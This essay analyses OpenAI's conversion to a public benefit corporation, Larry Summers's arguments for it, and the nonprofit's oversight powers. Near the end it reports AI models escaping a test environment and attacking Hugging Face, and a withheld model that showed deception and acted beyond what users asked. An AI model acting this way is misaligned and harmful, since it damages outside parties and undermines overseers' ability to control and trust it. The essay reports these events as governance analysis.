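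If a company lists its shares on a national exchange, shareholders can sue with 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company of OpenAI's size, going public would cut the minimum stake needed to sue by a factor of about 8,500.

Few of the investors who can clear the higher bar would want to enforce the company's public purpose. An investor with a $17 billion stake in OpenAI has an interest in its profits and little reason to object to its pursuit of them. Not For Private Gain called the PBC's obligation "toothless in practice" and said that no shareholder had enforced a PBC's public purpose in any reported case since Delaware created the form more than a decade earlier.

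The nonprofit is the exception. It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, its directors still owe their duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can still supervise them. If the PBC neglected its purpose, the nonprofit could sue or replace the PBC's directors, and the attorneys general could press the nonprofit to act. This is a real safeguard, but it exists because a charity controls the PBC, so it isn't an argument for PBCs in themselves. It also works badly if the same people sit on both boards, since they would have to sue or replace themselves.

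### Does the law stop a charity from controlling a company?

Summers's third claim is the weakest. When he made it, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit company for more than five years. The nonprofit wholly owned a separate entity that existed only to manage the business.

Federal tax law has a limit that sounds like the one he described. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, generally can't own more than 20% of a business's voting stock, including shares its insiders own. The rule is meant to stop rich families from running their companies through tax-exempt foundations. It generally doesn't apply to public charities, which get their support from more sources, and OpenAI's nonprofit filed its tax returns as a public charity.

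The worry is more reasonable if the nonprofit could lose its status as a public charity. To keep that status, an organization usually has to show that enough of its support comes from the public. A nonprofit that collected huge dividends from an AI company and few donations could fail that test, become a private foundation and run into the 20% limit. Summers may have had this in mind. But that risk would be a reason to plan the nonprofit's finances carefully, and using a PBC wouldn't avoid it, because the limit also covers voting stock in PBCs.

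The Internal Revenue Service took the opposite approach in a 1998 ruling on charities that put their hospitals into joint companies with for-profit partners. In its first example, the charity appointed most of the joint company's board, the company's documents put charitable purposes ahead of profit, and the charity kept its tax exemption. In the second, the partners shared control equally, the documents gave charitable purposes no such priority, and the charity lost its exemption. The first structure looks a lot like the one OpenAI already had.

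Summers may have meant the narrower point that a charity's directors can't run a business for its investors' benefit, which OpenAI itself complained about two months later. That is true, but it limits the purposes for which a charity may use its control, and anyone who wanted the mission to come first would consider that limit the point of the arrangement.

### The money

Summers had a much stronger case on raising capital. Two weeks before the interview, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on terms that let the investors ask for their money back if it didn't change its structure within two years. Evidently OpenAI could still raise money under its old structure, but only from investors who expected that structure to be replaced.

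Investors disliked the profit cap most. It limited their returns and gave them an unfamiliar kind of stake that was hard to compare with shares in other companies. When OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025, it said it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". It said capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival will want a good reason to accept capped ones.

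Horwitz recounts that some hospitals that switched from nonprofit to for-profit made the same argument, saying they needed capital for equipment and buildings. Nonprofits can raise money through donations and tax-exempt debt, and in the 1970s nonprofit hospitals could raise it more cheaply than for-profit ones. A hospital with steady revenue can also borrow against it. But OpenAI needed far larger sums for computers that might not pay off for years, and people who take that risk usually want shares.

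None of this required the nonprofit to give up control. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) counts the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk among the world's nonprofit enterprises. Novo Nordisk sells shares to the public, but a foundation holds most of the votes. OpenAI has a similar structure. Its May 2025 plan removed the cap and kept the nonprofit in charge, and investors later valued the company at $852 billion.

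The need for capital therefore justifies ordinary shares, and probably the end of the cap, although the nonprofit gave up a claim that could be worth an enormous amount if OpenAI builds AGI. It is less clear that investors also needed directors who could weigh profits against the mission. OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares in a PBC whose charter put the mission first on every question, as the campaigners proposed. Some investors might have refused or paid less, but investors did accept a charter that puts the mission first on safety, where it could cost them most.

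## How did the restructuring change while Summers was on the board, and how was the board judged?

The plan OpenAI's board published on December 27, 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. When the restructuring closed ten months later, the nonprofit still chose the company's directors, and a committee of its board could stop the company from releasing a model.

| | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 settlement |
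|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The PBC's own board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The nonprofit, by means not yet settled | The nonprofit, which appoints all the PBC's directors and can remove them |
| What the nonprofit owns | Shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion | A large stake, with no figure given | 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares later |
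| Whether the mission comes first | No, directors balance it against other interests | No, directors balance it against other interests | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no |

### Giving up control, then keeping it

The December plan separated the nonprofit from the business. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been one of the richest charities in history, but it would have had very little to do with AGI, even though its whole purpose concerns AGI.

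The December post said OpenAI would make its mission the PBC's public benefit, so Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) is unfair to complain that OpenAI hadn't even committed to this. But the nonprofit, as a minority shareholder, couldn't have replaced directors who gave the mission too little weight. Its reported $30 billion stake was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

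Musk had already asked a federal court to block the conversion, as Ghaffary (2024) noted in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*. On February 10, 2025, he and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. He said he wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-focused force for good" again.

Summers told Bloomberg Television the next day that as a board member he had received no "formal communication of any kind outside of media reports", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Director Larry Summers Says He Has Not Received Musk Bid* (2025). When the interviewer asked whether the bid could complicate the restructuring, Summers said OpenAI would address that "if and when the board actually receives an offer". Altman told Bloomberg the same day that Musk was "probably just trying to slow us down".

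Summers gave the better answer for a charity director, because the board couldn't judge whether an offer served the mission before seeing it. But in it he gave no hint of what he thought about the bid or the restructuring.

Musk's bid failed, but it was awkward for the board because it was more than three times the reported $30 billion value of the nonprofit's stake. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Musk wanted control and the $30 billion was for a minority holding. Still, the December plan would have had the nonprofit give up control, and a charity's directors shouldn't give up an asset for much less than it is worth.

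On May 5 the board changed course, and OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC as well as own a large part of it. Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The two were similar in who would choose the directors, but the new plan removed the profit caps and the requirement that directors put the mission first. Altman said investors were happy to keep funding OpenAI on these terms.

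The May announcement doesn't show whether Summers pushed for the change, went along with it or opposed it. Only Taylor and Altman signed it, and they gave no vote count. The new plan kept the PBC he had defended the previous October but did not reflect his point about legal limits on a nonprofit's control.

Summers presumably voted for the final terms of the restructuring, since he was still a director and OpenAI says the board approved them unanimously. OpenAI didn't publish a list of who voted.

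### What the attorneys general secured

By September the terms had improved. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion and said the PBC's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the final terms on October 28.

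Jennings's conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The California Department of Justice (2025) obtained the same rule in its signed agreement with OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC's board meetings but can't serve on that board.

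In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had already told governments that the committee could delay a model until any safety concerns were resolved. The attorneys general kept that power in the nonprofit and wrote it into agreements they can enforce. This was worth doing, because a committee of the PBC would have answered to a board with shareholders to please. Summers was not one of the committee's four members in the autumn of 2025.

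Only the nonprofit can appoint directors to the PBC's board, but it does not have sole power to remove them. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. This would be difficult in practice. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares in October 2025, so investors would have needed about 90% of the other shares to remove a director against its wishes. Microsoft, with 27%, could have blocked the removal on its own. The nonprofit's protection will weaken if OpenAI issues new shares that reduce its percentage.

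The nonprofit lost more over AGI, because the board can no longer cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI has built it. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any with human-level intelligence, and an independent panel must verify a declaration of AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The board gave up its strongest leverage over OpenAI's largest investor. It also gave up the option of keeping AGI off the market if that would be best for humanity, which Not For Private Gain called "a poignant loss".

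It is hard to tell whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Before the restructuring it reportedly held about 2% of the company and a right to all the profits above the caps. Its new 26% stake is much better if OpenAI does well without building AGI, but perhaps far worse if it builds AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

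The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The public can't check the numbers, but the investment bank Moelis did when Jennings hired it to analyze the deal.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for favoring speed over caution. The warrant does reward growth, but OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so rushing out one risky model would do little to increase it, and a disaster could make the warrant worthless.

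### Who changed the board's mind?

The board said it had made the decision itself. Taylor wrote in May that it had first heard from civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) also cited "serious deliberation" and accused Musk of "harassment and misinformation". Jennings's office described her role more strongly, saying the new plan came "after engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

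The attorneys general probably mattered most. They could go to court to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted an assurance that they wouldn't. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before the board published its first plan, and she gave her assurance only after OpenAI accepted her conditions. If the directors had wanted a strict safety rule from the start, they could have put one in the December plan.

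The campaigners could not block the restructuring, but they may have influenced its terms. The charter that the attorneys general obtained in October goes part of the way toward the one the campaign had requested in May. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the campaign's letters, credits public pressure with helping the attorneys general. He is not a neutral judge of his own campaign, and Jennings had been at work for six months before the campaign's open letter appeared in April. But the state officials were facing a very rich company with very good lawyers, and public support probably helped them.

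Musk's bid may have accidentally helped keep the nonprofit in charge by giving the directors their own reason to want that. A week after the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. That motive could explain why the nonprofit kept the power to choose the PBC's directors, but not the rule on safety, which does nothing to keep a hostile buyer out.

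### The verdicts

OpenAI calls its new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, said he was "thrilled" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff dismissed the agreement as a "hastily arranged deal", although the review had lasted more than a year (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

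The campaigners at Not For Private Gain gave the most careful verdict, counting 20 concessions and calling the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". They welcomed the rule that put the mission first on safety, but regretted that it didn't explicitly cover other conflicts with profit, such as lobbying.

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the settlement was certainly better than the December plan, harder to call great compared with the old structure, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. That mixed verdict seems right. The December plan was a low standard, and several of the 20 concessions, including the nonprofit's control and its safety committee, kept at least part of what OpenAI already had. The board deserves some credit for accepting the concessions, but less than if it had proposed them.

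Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" and saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. This goes too far, because firing Altman in 2023 was about as forceful an attempt as a board can make. But the attempt failed, which gave Weissman reason to doubt that the nonprofit's formal power meant much.

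### One group of directors, two boards

The most serious objection to the settlement is that the directors who have to carry it out served on both boards. In October 2025 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it wanted "to avoid fragmented governance". That reason has some merit, because the old directors struggled to learn what the company was doing, and a nonprofit board with no members on the PBC's board might learn even less.

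But these directors now have two sets of duties. Suppose the PBC considers spending $100 million to defeat a law that would be good for the public but bad for the company's profits. The directors may approve the spending for the sake of profit in their role at the PBC, but might then have to replace themselves for it as directors of the nonprofit.

The two duties align on safety, so the overlap does less legal harm there. It can still do practical harm, because people who spend most of their time on a company's growth may start to see risks as the company does. Not For Private Gain warned that if the directors' main loyalty is to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them becomes "effectively meaningless".

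The attorneys general required annual training for directors who sit on both boards, which seems a weak remedy. They also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. That is better, though two people can't outvote the rest of the board.

### The record since Summers left

Summers resigned three weeks after the deal closed, so he had almost no part in carrying it out. Events since then are better evidence for judging the deal's terms than for judging him.

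In May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found only that he had sued too late. The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or kept its promises, whether the restructuring served the mission, or whether the nonprofit got a fair price. It also doesn't stop the attorneys general from enforcing their own agreements.

Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best sign so far that the committee does real work, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

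Taylor's testimony was less encouraging. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may just have phrased it clumsily. But Taylor chairs both boards, and the nonprofit's main job in the new structure is to check the PBC's decisions on safety.

OpenAI faced a much harder test that summer. On July 21 it disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

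OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but hasn't said whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If the committee didn't hear about them, OpenAI still has the problem it had in 2023, when its part-time directors knew only what management told them. It would be worse if the committee did hear about them, because that would mean it let the tests go on anyway.

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The campaigners rated five of the 20 commitments as met, eight as presumably met because OpenAI publishes so little about them, and three as possibly broken, including the rule that only the mission counts on safety. Two new directors had joined in July, but they sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and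 each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

The OpenAI Foundation's next appointment was more promising. On September 9 it announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He will observe the PBC's board without a vote, so he appears to fill the second seat that the attorneys general required, seven weeks before the deadline.

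In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that his joining neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices in particular. Few directors would be more likely to take responsibility for safety, though he is one part-time member of a committee that may still have no staff.

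Less than three weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

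Jain works for the company and explained the decision to stop the release by the company's own standards, which suggests that management made it. The nonprofit has a committee for this kind of decision, and it may have pressed for this one in private. If management did stop the release on its own, that reflects well on OpenAI's caution, but it is weak evidence that the nonprofit could stop a launch that management wanted.
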